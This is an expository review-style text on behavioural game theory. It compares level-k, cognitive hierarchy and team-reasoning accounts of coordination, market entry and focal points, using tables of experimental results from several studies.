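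### When the size of the prize changes

The level-k prediction is the same whether the larger prize is slightly better than the smaller one or a hundred times better. As long as *a* is above 1, L1 players go In and L2 players stay Out. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and point out that people often respond to such differences.

The 2010 version of their review extends the criticism to cognitive hierarchy models, but the criticism does not hold for the Poisson form of those models. With a mean level of 1.5, an L2 player believes some partners are L0 and expects her partner to play In with probability 0.8. In is then worth 0.2*a* to her and Out is worth 0.8, so she switches to In once *a* is above 4. Higher levels also have switching points. In the table below, the level-k column uses a *v* of 62%, and the figures in brackets are coordination rates.

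| Value of *a* | Share going In, equilibrium | Share going In, level-k | Share going In, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% (48%) | 62% (47%) | 59% (48%) |
| 3 | 75% (38%) | 62% (47%) | 64% (46%) |
| 10 | 91% (17%) | 62% (47%) | 89% (20%) |

The cognitive hierarchy model follows the equilibrium fairly closely as the prize grows, but it therefore loses most of the coordination advantage at high values of *a*. The two models thus give very different predictions when the prizes are unequal enough, and an experiment that varied *a* could distinguish between them.

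Crawford and colleagues suggest improving level-k by adding payoff-sensitive errors, such as logit errors. With a logit precision of 1, an L1 player goes In 56% of the time when *a* is 1.5, 73% when it is 3 and 99% when it is 10. But an L2 player who ignores these errors is sure that her partner will go In. She expects 0 from In and 1 from Out, so she stays Out 73% of the time whatever *a* is. This helps explain why Crawford and colleagues expect adding errors to improve the model but probably not to make it fully accurate.

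### Why market entry looked like magic

Businesses face a similar problem when a market has room for only some of them. In the entry game that Camerer and colleagues analysed, 12 players decided at the same time whether to enter a market with room for 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of them. Players who entered earned 1 if the market was not overcrowded and 0 if it was, while those who stayed out earned 0.5. The players could not discuss who should enter.

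Entry nevertheless rose steadily with the number of places and was close to the equilibrium prediction. Daniel Kahneman had seen the same thing in trial experiments and wrote in 1988 that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". Crawford and colleagues add that the number of entrants in such experiments was usually closer to the number of places than it would be in the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone randomises.

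The cognitive hierarchy explains this with the same mechanism as in Battle of the Sexes. Suppose the market is very large and has room for a fraction *d* of the players. L0 players enter half the time, so L1 players enter only if *d* is above one half. If *d* is below one half, L2 players expect only L0 players to enter, which amounts to 0.5/(1 + *τ*) of the others when the mean level is *τ*. If *d* is above one half, they expect L1 players to enter as well, for a total of (0.5 + *τ*)/(1 + *τ*). In both cases, L2 players enter only if *d* is larger than the fraction they expect. Each higher level likewise enters only if it expects the lower levels to leave room, almost as if the players were deciding one after another.

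Camerer and colleagues estimated a *τ* of 0.73 from the entry data. The predictions below use that value and treat the market as very large. The level-k column again assumes that 62% of players are at odd levels and does not allow for errors.

| Room in the market | Equilibrium entry | Cognitive hierarchy entry | Level-k entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 (17%) | 17% | 24% | 38% |
| 4 of 12 (33%) | 33% | 37% | 38% |
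| 8 of 12 (67%) | 67% | 63% | 62% |
| 10 of 12 (83%) | 83% | 76% | 62% |

The cognitive hierarchy model also predicts people's main departure from equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues report that too many players enter when there are few places and too few enter when there are many. Level-k predicts the same direction, but with a single step at the point where there are places for half the players. Odd levels enter only above that point and even levels only below it, so the model predicts the same entry for two places as for four. Camerer and colleagues consider this too crude, because actual entry rises smoothly with the number of places. Crawford and colleagues reply that payoffs in most of the experiments fell as more people entered, so logit errors would smooth the level-k prediction too.

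The cognitive hierarchy's better fit depends on the questionable assumption that many players are L0 and enter by tossing a coin. At a *τ* of 0.73, they make up 48% of players, and their random choices produce too much entry in small markets and too little in large ones. Studies that estimate L0 separately from errors usually find almost no such players. Some of the supposed L0 players may be higher-level players who make mistakes, but entry rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

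A larger experiment could test a prediction that the model's designers did not build in. If *τ* is above about 1.25, entry should dip slightly as the market's capacity passes half the number of players, because L1 players start to enter at that point and many higher-level players stay out to avoid them. Camerer and colleagues suggest looking for this dip in groups of 100, by comparing a market with room for 49 to one with room for 51.

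## Does the model explain how people coordinate on a label?

A level-k model with a uniform L0 makes no prediction when two players try to match on heads or tails, because the options differ only in name. Yet most of Schelling's respondents said heads. Economists have two main explanations for how people coordinate on a label. In one, players choose what they think a naive person would choose. In the other, they look for a rule that would lead them to the same choice if both followed it.

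### Following the crowd or finding a rule

An option has *primary salience* if it appeals to people who aren't thinking about anyone else's choice, for example because it is famous or they like it. It has *secondary salience* if players choose it because they expect it to have primary salience for others. The distinction comes from *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994), an experimental study of pure coordination games. Suppose you have to name the same colour as a stranger. If your favourite is green, green has primary salience for you. But if you expect most people to pick blue, blue has secondary salience, and you say blue.

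This fits easily into a level-k model in which L0 players follow primary salience and L1 players follow secondary salience. If everyone agrees that blue is the most popular pick, higher-level players pick blue too, however small its lead. An option that hardly anyone would pick, or expect others to pick, can't become a focal point in this way.

The second explanation is team reasoning, a theory that Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed in the 1990s. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" and then does her part. Suppose two players each receive the same four photographs, of three women and one man, and win $5 each if they choose the same person. The photographs are shuffled, so the players can't coordinate by choosing the first one. If both follow the rule "choose a woman", they match a third of the time and win $1.67 each on average, whereas the rule "choose the man" always wins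 them $5 each. Team reasoners therefore choose the man, even if neither would have picked him without a partner to match.

A level-k player has to predict what her partner will do before she can choose, whereas a team reasoner starts with a plan for both players and expects her partner to do the same. "Choose the odd one out" is often a good plan because it singles out one option, but it works only if both players notice the same difference.

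The two theories also disagree about some games in which the options differ only in their payoffs. Suppose there are five options. A match on any of four of them pays both players 10, and a match on the fifth pays both 9. If nothing else distinguishes the four 10s, the options are worth this much on average:

| What a player expects her partner to do | Value of choosing one of the 10s | Value of choosing the 9 |
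|---|---|---|
| Choose at random among all five (L1) | 2 | 1.8 |
| Choose at random among the 10s (L2 and above) | 2.5 | 0 |
| Follow the same rule as she does (team reasoning) | 2.5 | 9 |

Level-k players all choose one of the four 10s, so they match only a quarter of the time. Team reasoners choose the 9 because, although it pays slightly less, it is the only prize they can both identify. The level-k prediction would reverse if L0 chose the 9 more than about 22% of the time, instead of the 20% that random choice implies, because L1 and every higher level would then choose the 9 as well. But a naive player seems more likely to be drawn to the larger payoffs, which would strengthen L1's preference for the 10s.

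Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, designed new games to separate team reasoning from best-responding to a partner who chooses at random. The results were inconsistent with the latter. This counts against a uniform L0 in such games, but not against an L0 that favours some options over others.

### Picking, guessing and coordinating

To compare the theories in games with names, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, used the same sets of names in three tasks:

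1. In the picking task, people simply chose a name, and their pay did not depend on which one.
2. In the guessing task, they guessed what a picker had chosen and earned money if they were right.
3. In the coordination task, they earned money if they chose the same name as a partner.

In the level-k model, pickers behave like L0 players and guessers behave like L1 players. Coordinating players should therefore choose much the same names as guessers. They may concentrate even more on the favourites, because players at L2 and above follow the most common guess. Team reasoners may instead settle on a name that few people pick or guess.

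The researchers ran one experiment in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham, and got opposite results. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, illustrate this with two sets of cities, each containing four capitals and one non-capital.

| Experiment | Cities | Key choice | Guessed it | Chose it to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon, Madrid | Mannheim | 17% | 44% |
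| Nottingham | Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague, Rome | Paris | 51% | 61% |

The Mannheim result is hard for level-k to explain. Only 17% of guessers expected a picker to choose Mannheim, less than the 20% expected from random guessing. An L1 player with similar beliefs would have little reason to choose it, and so would an L2 player who expected L1 players to think that way. A team reasoner would have an obvious reason to choose it, because Mannheim is the only city on the list that isn't a capital.

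In Nottingham, people coordinated on the city that most of them expected a picker to choose, as level-k predicts. This is weaker evidence against team reasoning than the Mannheim result is against level-k, because two players could also reach Paris by following the rule "choose the most famous city", if they agree about which city that is. The Nottingham players rejected one other rule, "choose the town that isn't a capital", which would have led them to Calais.

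Bardsley and colleagues concluded that most people at each site had found a common way of thinking about the problem, which they took as a sign of considerable skill. The results leave doubt about how well that skill served the Amsterdam players. With 44% choosing Mannheim, two randomly chosen players could have matched as little as 27% of the time, depending on how the other choices were spread, compared with 20% if everyone had chosen at random. With 61% choosing Paris, the minimum is 41%. The sites used different sets of names, so these two examples can't show whether the Dutch and English players thought differently. Paris may have stood out more in its set than any capital did in the other.

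### Does picking reveal the right L0?

Crawford and colleagues find this design appealing but question its central assumption. They point out that an L1 player knows whether she is playing a coordination game or guessing what a picker chose. She may expect a naive person to behave differently in the game than when picking a name for no particular reason. If so, the picking task measures the wrong L0 and the guessing task measures the wrong L1.

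Crawford and colleagues also suspect that picking mixes up what people notice with what they like. Someone may pick Lisbon because she enjoyed a holiday there, even though she finds Mannheim more eye-catching. If L1 players in a coordination game imagine a naive partner who picks the most eye-catching name, they could choose Mannheim without any team reasoning. The instructions may not have separated the two motives, since Bardsley and colleagues treated "just picking" as equivalent to choosing the label with the greatest immediate appeal. Crawford and colleagues would rather start with labels that stand out but have no pleasant or unpleasant associations.

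Wolff (2017), in *Elicited Salience and Salience-Based Level-k*, collected data on labels of this kind. The options were four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and different groups of people assessed them in nine different ways. Four of the measures bear on the objection:

| Task | First A | B | Second A | Last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a box | 21% | 38% | 35% | 6% |
| Guess how often pickers chose each box | 21% | 41% | 22% | 15% |
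| Make the same guess after playing a coordination game | 19% | 50% | 18% | 14% |
| Rate how conspicuous each box is, from 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

B came first in all nine measures, so for these labels it hardly matters which task an experimenter uses to find the most salient option. The size of its lead depended on the task. In the picking task it was only three percentage points ahead of the second A, though people who picked B also took the least time to decide. People who had just played a coordination game gave higher estimates for B, which gives some support to the idea that the game changes how people see the labels. But even these people were estimating what pickers had done, not what a naive player would do in the game, so their answers don't measure the disputed L0 directly.

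Neutral labels can make level-k and team reasoning hard to tell apart. Both theories predict that people will coordinate on B, because it is the most popular pick and also the only box with a different letter. To separate the theories, an experimenter needs an odd one out that people would not otherwise choose. Names and faces with associations are useful for this, but they also make it hardest to tell whether people chose an option because they liked it or because they noticed it.

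The objection is therefore reasonable, but it makes level-k much harder to test. If picking does not reveal L0, a researcher can explain the Amsterdam result by assuming that L0 favours Mannheim, but she then needs other evidence for that assumption. She can't say that L0 chooses Mannheim to help the players match, because that would make L0 strategic. She could say that L0 favours whichever name differs from the rest. That rule is non-strategic, but it should then apply to other sets of names too.

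### Famous names get in the way

Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested whether people coordinate on the odd one out when the other options are famous. Their subjects, business students at the University of California, San Diego, each received three cards, two naming American presidents and one naming a Chinese city. They shuffled the cards before looking at them, so they could not use the order to coordinate, and earned $5 if they chose the same card as an anonymous partner.

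Other students did the picking and guessing tasks. The experimenters gave a further group the cards and told them to look for the odd one out. They had first asked one person which card seemed different from the others, and students in this group earned $5 if they and a partner both chose that card. This shows whether people can find the odd one out when they know to look for it.

The city is the odd one out in every set. The last column gives the chance that two randomly chosen players in the coordination task would match.

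| Cards | Picked the city | Guessed the city | Chose it to coordinate | Chose it as the different one | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 48% | 46% | 64% | 87% | 47% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 40% | 51% | 38% | 92% | 33% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 27% | 16% | 22% | 80% | 34% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 71% | 76% | 74% | 94% | 58% |

When none of the cards was especially famous, 64% of the students coordinated on Tianjin. When all three were famous, only 38% chose Shanghai, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.005). The students then coordinated no better than chance, even though 92% of those told to look for the different card chose Shanghai. Replacing Shanghai with Tianjin alongside the famous presidents didn't help, because the students split between Lincoln and Washington.

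Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that people reason as a team when no option is famous, but mostly rely on salience when one is. The Tianjin result isn't enough to show team reasoning, because Tianjin was also the most common guess in its set, and an L2 player who knew that would choose it too. Suppose L1 players choose as the guessers did and everyone at a higher level chooses the most common guess. If a third of the players are at L2 or above, the predicted share for Tianjin is 46% plus a third of the remaining 54%, which equals the 64% observed.

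The same mixture fails in the sets with famous presidents. It predicts that 67% will choose Shanghai in the second set, where 38% did, and that 66% will choose Lincoln in the third, where 37% did. Level-k players who knew what others would guess should have coordinated fairly well in both. To explain why the actual players did not, the model has to assume that they disagreed about what is most salient to others or made many mistakes. The gap between the guesses and the coordination choices for Shanghai could be partly due to chance, since there were only 109 guessers and 58 coordinating players. Still, choices were spread almost evenly over three cards, which is weak support for the model as an account of how people coordinate.

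A second experiment, with photographs of three women and one man, gives clearer evidence of team reasoning.

| Photographs | Picked the man | Guessed the man | Chose him to coordinate | Chose him as the different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody famous | 19% | 33% | 57% | 87% |
| Everyone famous | 8% | 6% | 35% | 82% |
| Only the women famous | 10% | 8% | 25% | 75% |
| Only the man famous | 57% | 71% | 90% | 86% |

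With four unknown faces, the most common guess, at 41%, was one of the women. A level-k model anchored on these guesses predicts that she will be the focal point, and no mixture of levels changes that if players know what others guess. Yet only 23% of coordinating players chose her, while 57% chose the man.

Even among four celebrities, the man's share rose from 6% of guesses to 35% of coordination choices, while the actress Jennifer Lawrence's fell from 51% to 27%. Some players evidently chose the man as the odd one out, but too few for the group to benefit. Two players drawn at random would have matched about 26% of the time, against 25% by chance. Famous options seem to weaken team reasoning without eliminating it, as Gneezy and Rottenstreich acknowledge.

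If L0 were instead drawn to whatever is different, L1 and higher players should choose the man among unknown faces, as most people did, but they should also choose Shanghai over Lincoln and Washington, which most people did not. An L0 that responds to both difference and fame might fit all the sets, but a researcher would need to measure how strongly each attracts a naive player. Otherwise, she could adjust their relative weights to fit whatever people chose.

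### Which rules come to mind?

Team reasoning also has trouble explaining the famous sets. If people look for the rule that would work best for both of them, they should choose Shanghai, and nearly all the students could find it when told to look for the different card. But in the coordination game, a player has to think of "choose the different one" herself and expect her partner to think of it too. She may not think of it if three famous names lead her to wonder which is the most famous.

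The theory therefore needs to specify which rules players will consider. Bacharach's variable frame theory is one attempt to do this. It assumes that players describe their options using the categories they notice, then choose the description that would give the highest payoff if both acted on it. Someone who notices that the photographs show three women and a man can choose between "a woman" and "the man", and "the man" gives the better chance of a match. The theory also assumes that players often think of choosing "a famous one" but not "one who isn't famous".

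This still leads to the wrong answer when an unknown man appears with three famous women. If both players choose "a famous one", they have only a one-in-three chance of matching, because the label fits all three women. If both choose "the man", they always match. Variable frame theory predicts that people will choose the man, but only 25% did. Fame seems to draw attention away from a better category even when it doesn't single out one person.

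Fame and liking often go together, so students might have favoured Lincoln and Washington because they liked them. Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested this in a small pilot study with three airlines that students typically had no strong feelings about: American, United and jetBlue. When asked to pick the odd one out, 82% chose jetBlue. When trying to coordinate, only 20% did, and the rest split evenly between the two more prominent airlines. Liking therefore doesn't seem to be necessary for people to coordinate on prominent options.

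People don't readily learn to choose the odd one out, either. In a third experiment, students played seven rounds with a new partner each time, and after each round they saw how everyone in their session had chosen. In one group of sessions, the options in every round were the actors Jennifer Lawrence, Scarlett Johansson and Adam Driver. In a separate check, 84 of 100 people had identified Driver as the different one. The median session's matching rate rose from 37% in the first round to 85% in the last, mostly because players switched to whichever actor had been most popular at the start. The share choosing Driver fell from 22% to 13%.

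In the other sessions, students saw a different set of names each round, such as Honda, Toyota and the Pacific Ocean, and finished with the three actors. They could not copy an earlier majority, so to improve they had to learn a rule that applied to new sets. The share choosing the odd one out rose to about half in the fifth and sixth rounds, then fell back to 30% with the actors. The typical matching rate in that last round was 34%, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

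Keeping the same partner may make a shared rule easier to learn. Gneezy and Rottenstreich describe a 2012 experiment by Alberti, Sugden and Tsutsui in which pairs stayed together over many rounds and tried to choose the same picture from new sets. After each round, players learned their partner's choice. At first they tended to choose pictures they liked, but many pairs gradually developed their own conventions and matched more often than chance, sometimes on pictures neither player liked.

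## When do people reason in levels, and when do they ask what is best for both?

When every match pays both players the same, neither loses anything by following a focal point. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that labels help players coordinate much less once the players prefer different matches, even if the payoffs differ by only a few cents.

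### A ten-cent conflict

In the main experiment, two players each chose X or Y and earned nothing unless they matched. X was the more prominent label. In one version, every match paid both players $5. In the others, Row earned more from matching on Y, and Column earned more from matching on X.

| Match on X pays (Row, Column) | Match on Y pays (Row, Column) | Row chose X | Column chose X | Chance of a match |
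|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly drawn Row player matches a randomly drawn Column player. With a ten-cent difference, it is 0.78 × 0.28 for X plus 0.22 × 0.72 for Y, or 38%. Players who tossed coins would have matched 50% of the time.

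Most players chose the label their partner preferred when ten cents was at stake, but their own favourite when a dollar or more was at stake. In both cases, Row and Column tended to choose different labels.

The label had almost no influence once the payoffs differed. If it had mattered, Column players, whose favourite was the prominent X, should have insisted on it more often than Row players insisted on theirs. Column players did insist more often in the ten-cent game (28% against 22%), but they insisted less often in the one-dollar game (61% against 67%).

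Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich explain the switch from giving way to insisting with a level-k model whose L0 responds to both labels and payoffs. Crawford's lecture slides, *Minicourse on “Level-k Thinking”*, show the calculation. When payoffs are equal, L0 chooses X more often than Y. When payoffs differ, L0 ignores the labels and chooses, with probability *p* a little above one half, the option that could earn her more.

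An L1 Row player therefore expects Column to choose X with probability *p*. In the ten-cent game, X is worth 5*p* to her and Y is worth 5.1(1 − *p*), so she gives way if *p* is above 5.1/10.1, or 0.505. In the one-dollar game she gives way only if *p* is above 6/11, or 0.545. Any *p* between those two numbers produces the switch. With a *p* of 0.52, for example:

| Row's payoff from a match on Y | What L1 expects from X | What L1 expects from Y | L1's choice |
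|---|---|---|---|
| $5.10 | $2.60 | $2.45 | Gives way (X) |
| $6 | $2.60 | $2.88 | Insists (Y) |
| $10 | $2.60 | $4.80 | Insists (Y) |

L1 Column players reason in the same way, and L2 players make the opposite choice from L1 players in the same role. If 70% of players are L1 and 30% are L2, the model predicts that 70% of Row players and 30% of Column players choose X in the ten-cent game, and that the two figures swap when more is at stake. All six predictions for the games with unequal payoffs are within ten percentage points of the data. When payoffs are equal, the model predicts that everyone chooses X, but only 76% did.

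The model fits the choices well, but only if *p* falls within a range four percentage points wide, which the researchers found from those same choices. An L0 that chose uniformly at random would not work, because L1 would then insist even over ten cents. An L0 that chose her favourite 60% of the time would not work either, because L1 would then still give way over a dollar.

The model also fits poorly with the unpaid pilot sessions in Chicago, where the labels were the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. With equal payoffs, 90% of players in each role chose Sears. When a match paid one player 100 and the other 101, 61% in one role and 58% in the other chose Sears. An L0 that produces the switch in the X–Y games predicts 70% and 30% instead. Because the payoffs were hypothetical, these results are weak evidence against a model of people playing for money,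 but they leave only one experiment that supports the switch.

### Why team reasoning is not enough

Faillo and colleagues assume that team reasoners rank joint plans by a group payoff that treats the two players alike, so a match that pays $5 and $5.10 is exactly as good as one that pays $5.10 and $5. Team reasoners can still use the labels to tell X from Y, so they should choose X about as readily as they do when payoffs are equal.

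Both players would earn more by following the label, including the player whose favourite is Y. In the ten-dollar game, Row would get $5 if both players followed it, but Row players averaged $3.64 given how people actually chose. People could probably see this solution, since most players chose X when payoffs were equal.

Crawford and colleagues define team reasoning more narrowly: a team reasoner follows a rule only if it is optimal for each player when both use it. They point out that such a rule rarely exists when payoffs differ a lot. This accounts for team reasoning's failure in the ten-dollar game but hardly in the ten-cent game, where any improvement in the chance of a match is worth far more than the difference between the prizes.

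*Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* reports that higher stakes increased coordination on the prominent label in symmetric games but made no difference in asymmetric ones. In the asymmetric games, coordination stayed close to the rates that both the 2008 level-k model and the equilibrium with randomising players predict, so the result can't distinguish between the two explanations. It does suggest that lack of motivation was not why players failed to coordinate in those games.

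### Cues that tell each player what is hers

Labels help players coordinate more when the game looks like a division of property. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013), players proposed which objects to take from a shared stock. The follow-up by Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017), *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, describes a simple form of the layout. Each player has a base on a nine-by-nine grid with two discs on it. Without communicating, each player claims one disc, both or neither. If no disc is claimed by both players, each keeps the value of what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

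Suppose one disc is worth £11 to either player and the other is worth £10. Both players want the £11 disc, but they earn money only if they claim different discs, so this is a Battle of the Sexes. If each player's base is closer to a different disc, the players can follow the rule "take the one closer to you". If both discs are equally far from both bases, they have no comparable rule.

In the 2013 experiment, the nearness of the discs significantly improved coordination even when the players' interests conflicted. This contradicts the level-k model from the X–Y games, in which L0 uses labels only to break ties between payoffs. But for any cue, players coordinated less when their interests conflicted than when they did not, contrary to what team reasoning predicts.

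Isoni and colleagues mention two other cues that have helped people in games with a conflict: the players' sex, and which of them the experimenter describes as the first mover. Like nearness, these cues distinguish the players from each other, whereas a prominent X only distinguishes the options. Perhaps people accept the smaller prize more easily when a cue assigns it to them. But the bargaining table also differs from the X–Y game in other ways, such as letting players claim both discs.

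### Adding a compromise

In the X–Y games, no outcome treats the players equally. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich also ran games with three options, drawn as slices of a pie, one of them a different colour. Faillo and colleagues summarise four of these games. Each pair of numbers shows the two players' payoffs if both choose that slice.

| Plain slices | Coloured slice | Chose the coloured slice |
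|---|---|---|
| (6, 5) and (5, 6) | (5, 5) | 90% |
| (10, 5) and (5, 10) | (5, 5) | 83% |
| (6, 5) and (5, 6) | (7, 5) | 29% |
| (6, 7) and (7, 6) | (7, 5) | 7% |

Team reasoning predicts that players will choose the coloured slice in all four games, because players who aim for a plain slice can't tell which one to choose and will match only half the time. This prediction succeeds in the two games where the coloured slice pays both players the same and fails badly in the others. The 2008 level-k model fails where team reasoning succeeds. It predicts that nobody at L1 or above in the first game will choose a slice that pays 5 when another could pay 6, yet nearly everyone did.

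Colour may explain some of this, so Faillo and colleagues removed it. They had 126 students at the University of Trento play 18 games with three identical circles, each showing how many euros "you" and "the other" would get from a match. The students got no feedback until the end. In every game, two of the circles had mirrored payoffs, such as (10, 9) and (9, 10), and the third was different. Team reasoning always predicts the third circle, because it is the only one that both players can identify.

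In their level-k model, Faillo and colleagues assumed that L0 players choose uniformly at random, so an L1 player chooses the option with the largest payoff to herself. Level-k and team reasoning make different predictions in nine of the games, where team reasoning predicts that 100% of players choose the third circle and level-k predicts that almost nobody above L0 does.

| Mirrored circles | Third circle | Chose the third circle |
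|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (9, 8) | 12% |
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (9, 9) | 13% |
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (10, 9) | 15% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (8, 7) | 2% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (9, 8) | 6% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (8, 8) | 44% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (9, 9) | 69% |
| (12, 9) and (9, 12) | (11, 10) | 69% |
| (11, 9) and (9, 11) | (10, 10) | 89% |

Neither theory comes close to fitting the whole table. Adding one euro to one player's payoff in the third circle, from (9, 8) to (9, 9), raised the circle's share of choices from 6% to 69%. A level-k player would not react to this change, because either version of the circle pays less than the 10 euros she could get elsewhere.

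Faillo and colleagues conclude that equal payoffs in the third circle encourage team reasoning. They compared six pairs of games that differed in this respect, and in every pair, players chose the third circle more often when it paid them both the same. The increase was statistically significant at the 1% level in five of the pairs. They suggest that people more easily see themselves as doing their part in a joint plan if everyone gains equally from it.

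Players were also less likely to choose the third circle if each of the others was at least as good for both players and better for at least one. The difference was significant in all four comparisons. For example, 44% of players chose (8, 8) when the alternatives were (10, 9) and (9, 10), while 89% chose (10, 10) when the alternatives were (11, 9) and (9, 11). The effect can be strong. In the game with two (10, 10) circles and one (9, 9), only 13% chose (9, 9), even though players would get €9 each if both chose it and would average only €5 each if both picked randomly between the other two.

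Players might have had a reason to choose a 10 if they could agree on its position, such as "the one on the left". But choosing a 10 would have been the better plan only if they matched at least 90% of the time. In the layout with the clearest preference, 63% of those who avoided the third circle chose the left one, which raises the chance that two such players match from 50% to only 53%.

An earlier experiment with a similar game had given different results at its two sites. Bardsley and colleagues asked players to match on one of five options, four worth 10 to each player and one worth 9. In Amsterdam large majorities chose the 9, but in Nottingham players chose all five options about equally often. Players at both sites played these games in between the naming games, and Bardsley and colleagues suggest that the Amsterdam players may have learned from focal points like Mannheim to look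 for the odd one out among numbers as well.

### Two kinds of people, or two kinds of game?

In the table, 2% of the students chose the third circle in one game and 89% chose it in another, so the vast majority must have followed level-k in some games and team reasoning in others, rather than always reasoning the same way. Individuals differed more than chance would explain, but Faillo and colleagues found no separate types, except perhaps a small minority, under 10%, who always reasoned as a team.

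Changing the details of level-k doesn't remove the problem. In the cognitive hierarchy model, L1 and all higher levels still avoid the third circle. Dislike of inequality isn't enough to solve it either. To choose (9, 9) over (10, 9) for that reason, a player would have to give up €1, with no benefit to her partner, just to avoid being ahead.

A team-reasoning account fits play better if it assumes that some players are naive, noticing that (10, 10) is the best match but overlooking that there are two of them. More sophisticated players, who expect many partners to make this mistake, then avoid the 9 as well. Faillo and colleagues accept that such a model could reproduce the main patterns in their data, but it would not explain why ten cents of conflict made people stop using the label X.

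A mixture of the two modes also has trouble explaining choices in two games outside the table. In one, the mirrored circles both paid (10, 10) and the third paid (11, 9). All team reasoners should choose the third circle. So should half of the level-k players, because L1 players choose it in the role that gets 11 and L2 players choose it in the other role. Even L0 players should choose it a third of the time. Any mixture of these groups therefore predicts a share of at least a third, but only 17% of students chose it. The same problem arises in the other game, where the mirrored circles paid (11, 10) and (10, 11), the third paid (12, 9), and only 20% chose the third. In both games the third circle had the most unequal payoffs, and people seem to care about how a match divides the money in a way that neither theory includes.

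Bardsley and Ule found support for team reasoning in a different kind of game, which Faillo and colleagues describe as "risky coordination games". As in Hi-Lo, both players agree on which match is best. But mismatches also have payoffs, which Bardsley and Ule chose so that level-k reasoning would not lead to the best match.

The stag hunt with payoffs of 10, 7 and 0 has a similar structure, since L1 players take the hare although both players would prefer the stag. Team reasoning may therefore help explain why about half of the students in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment hunted stag in games where no L1 player should. But it would not explain why more of them hunted stag when the risk was low, because a team reasoner who trusts her partner to reason the same way sees no risk.

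### What players wrote to their teammates

Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, looked for direct evidence of how people reasoned. They repeated the four X–Y games and four pie games with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg, using the method in which teammates write to persuade each other. Three research assistants classified the 851 messages, counting a message as team reasoning if the writer looked for a rule that would lead both sides to the same choice.

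| Game | Any shared rule | Shared rule based on labels | Estimated average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| X–Y, equal payoffs | 47% | 45% | 0.5 |
| X–Y, 5 against 5.1 | 9% | 5% | 1.3 |
| X–Y, 5 against 6 | 14% | 5% | 1.4 |
| X–Y, 5 against 10 | 9% | 4% | 1.2 |
| Pie: all slices (5, 5) | 64% | 64% | 0.5 |
| Pie: (6, 6), (6, 6), coloured (5, 5) | 52% | 35% | 0.6 |
| Pie: (5, 6), (6, 5), coloured (6, 5) | 47% | 28% | 0.9 |
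| Pie: (6, 7), (7, 6), coloured (7, 5) | 51% | 11% | 1.1 |

In the X–Y games, nearly half of the messages proposed a shared rule when payoffs were equal, but about one in ten did when payoffs differed at all. Estimated levels more than doubled with the same change. One student in the ten-cent game (four euro cents at the experiment's exchange rate) wrote that a team could afford to give in over so little, that the other team would think so too, and that the student's own team should therefore choose its favourite. This is just how an L2 player reasons in the 2008 model.

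The divide is smaller in the pie games. Van Elten and Penczynski emphasise the decline in rules based on labels, but players still proposed some shared rule in about half of the messages in the unequal pie games. In 40 of the 107 messages in the last game, players argued for dropping the coloured slice because another slice was at least as good for both sides. That is a sensible joint plan, but it leaves two slices over which the teams disagree. Two randomly drawn teams would have matched 37% of the time, only slightly more often than the 33% expected by chance.

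The two kinds of reasoning are also hard to separate within a single message. If someone recommends X because it comes first and the other team will probably choose it too, she could be best-responding to a naive player or proposing a rule for everyone. The assistants judged that 155 of the 209 messages with a rule based on labels might also contain one step of level-k reasoning. In theory, team reasoners ask "what should we do?", but Van Elten and Penczynski found only two possible cases of a writer taking the point of view of both teams together. The messages show people looking for a common rule, but hardly any who thought of the other team as part of their group.

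The messages support the main assumption of the 2008 model. In the ten-cent game, 92 messages might have contained at least one step of reasoning. The writer imagined a naive player going for her own higher payoff in 70 of these messages and following a label in only nine.

The students' choices, however, did not show the switch that the model was built to explain. About 55% of students in each role insisted on their own favourite in the ten-cent game, compared with 22% and 28% in 2008, and the shares were similar when the payoff difference was larger. If players expect a naive opponent to take the higher payoff every time, rather than 52% of the time, L1 players give way whatever the prize and L2 players always insist. The students were split almost evenly between L1 and L2, which would produce roughly the even mix of choices that Van Elten and Penczynski observed.

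In each game, between 21% and 30% of the students wrote nothing, though they chose much like the others. A student may also have thought about both kinds of argument and written down only the more persuasive one. Van Elten and Penczynski can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely because people in other experiments with the same method wrote out higher-level arguments when they had them.

### Can anyone tell in advance which reasoning a game will prompt?

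The idea that how people reason depends on the game is useful only if researchers can apply it before they see the players' choices. Otherwise, they could attribute any success at coordinating to team reasoning and any failure to level-k reasoning.

Van Elten and Penczynski suggest expecting level-k reasoning by default when the two players' payoffs differ, and team reasoning based on labels when they don't. Eight of the nine Trento games in the table have unequal payoffs in at least one circle, so the default predicts that few people will choose the third circle in those games. That was correct in four of them, but in the other four between 44% and 89% of people chose it. Van Elten and Penczynski allow for exceptions where the benefits of team reasoning are large and obvious, and cite the Trento experiment as an example, but they do not say how large or obvious the benefits must be.

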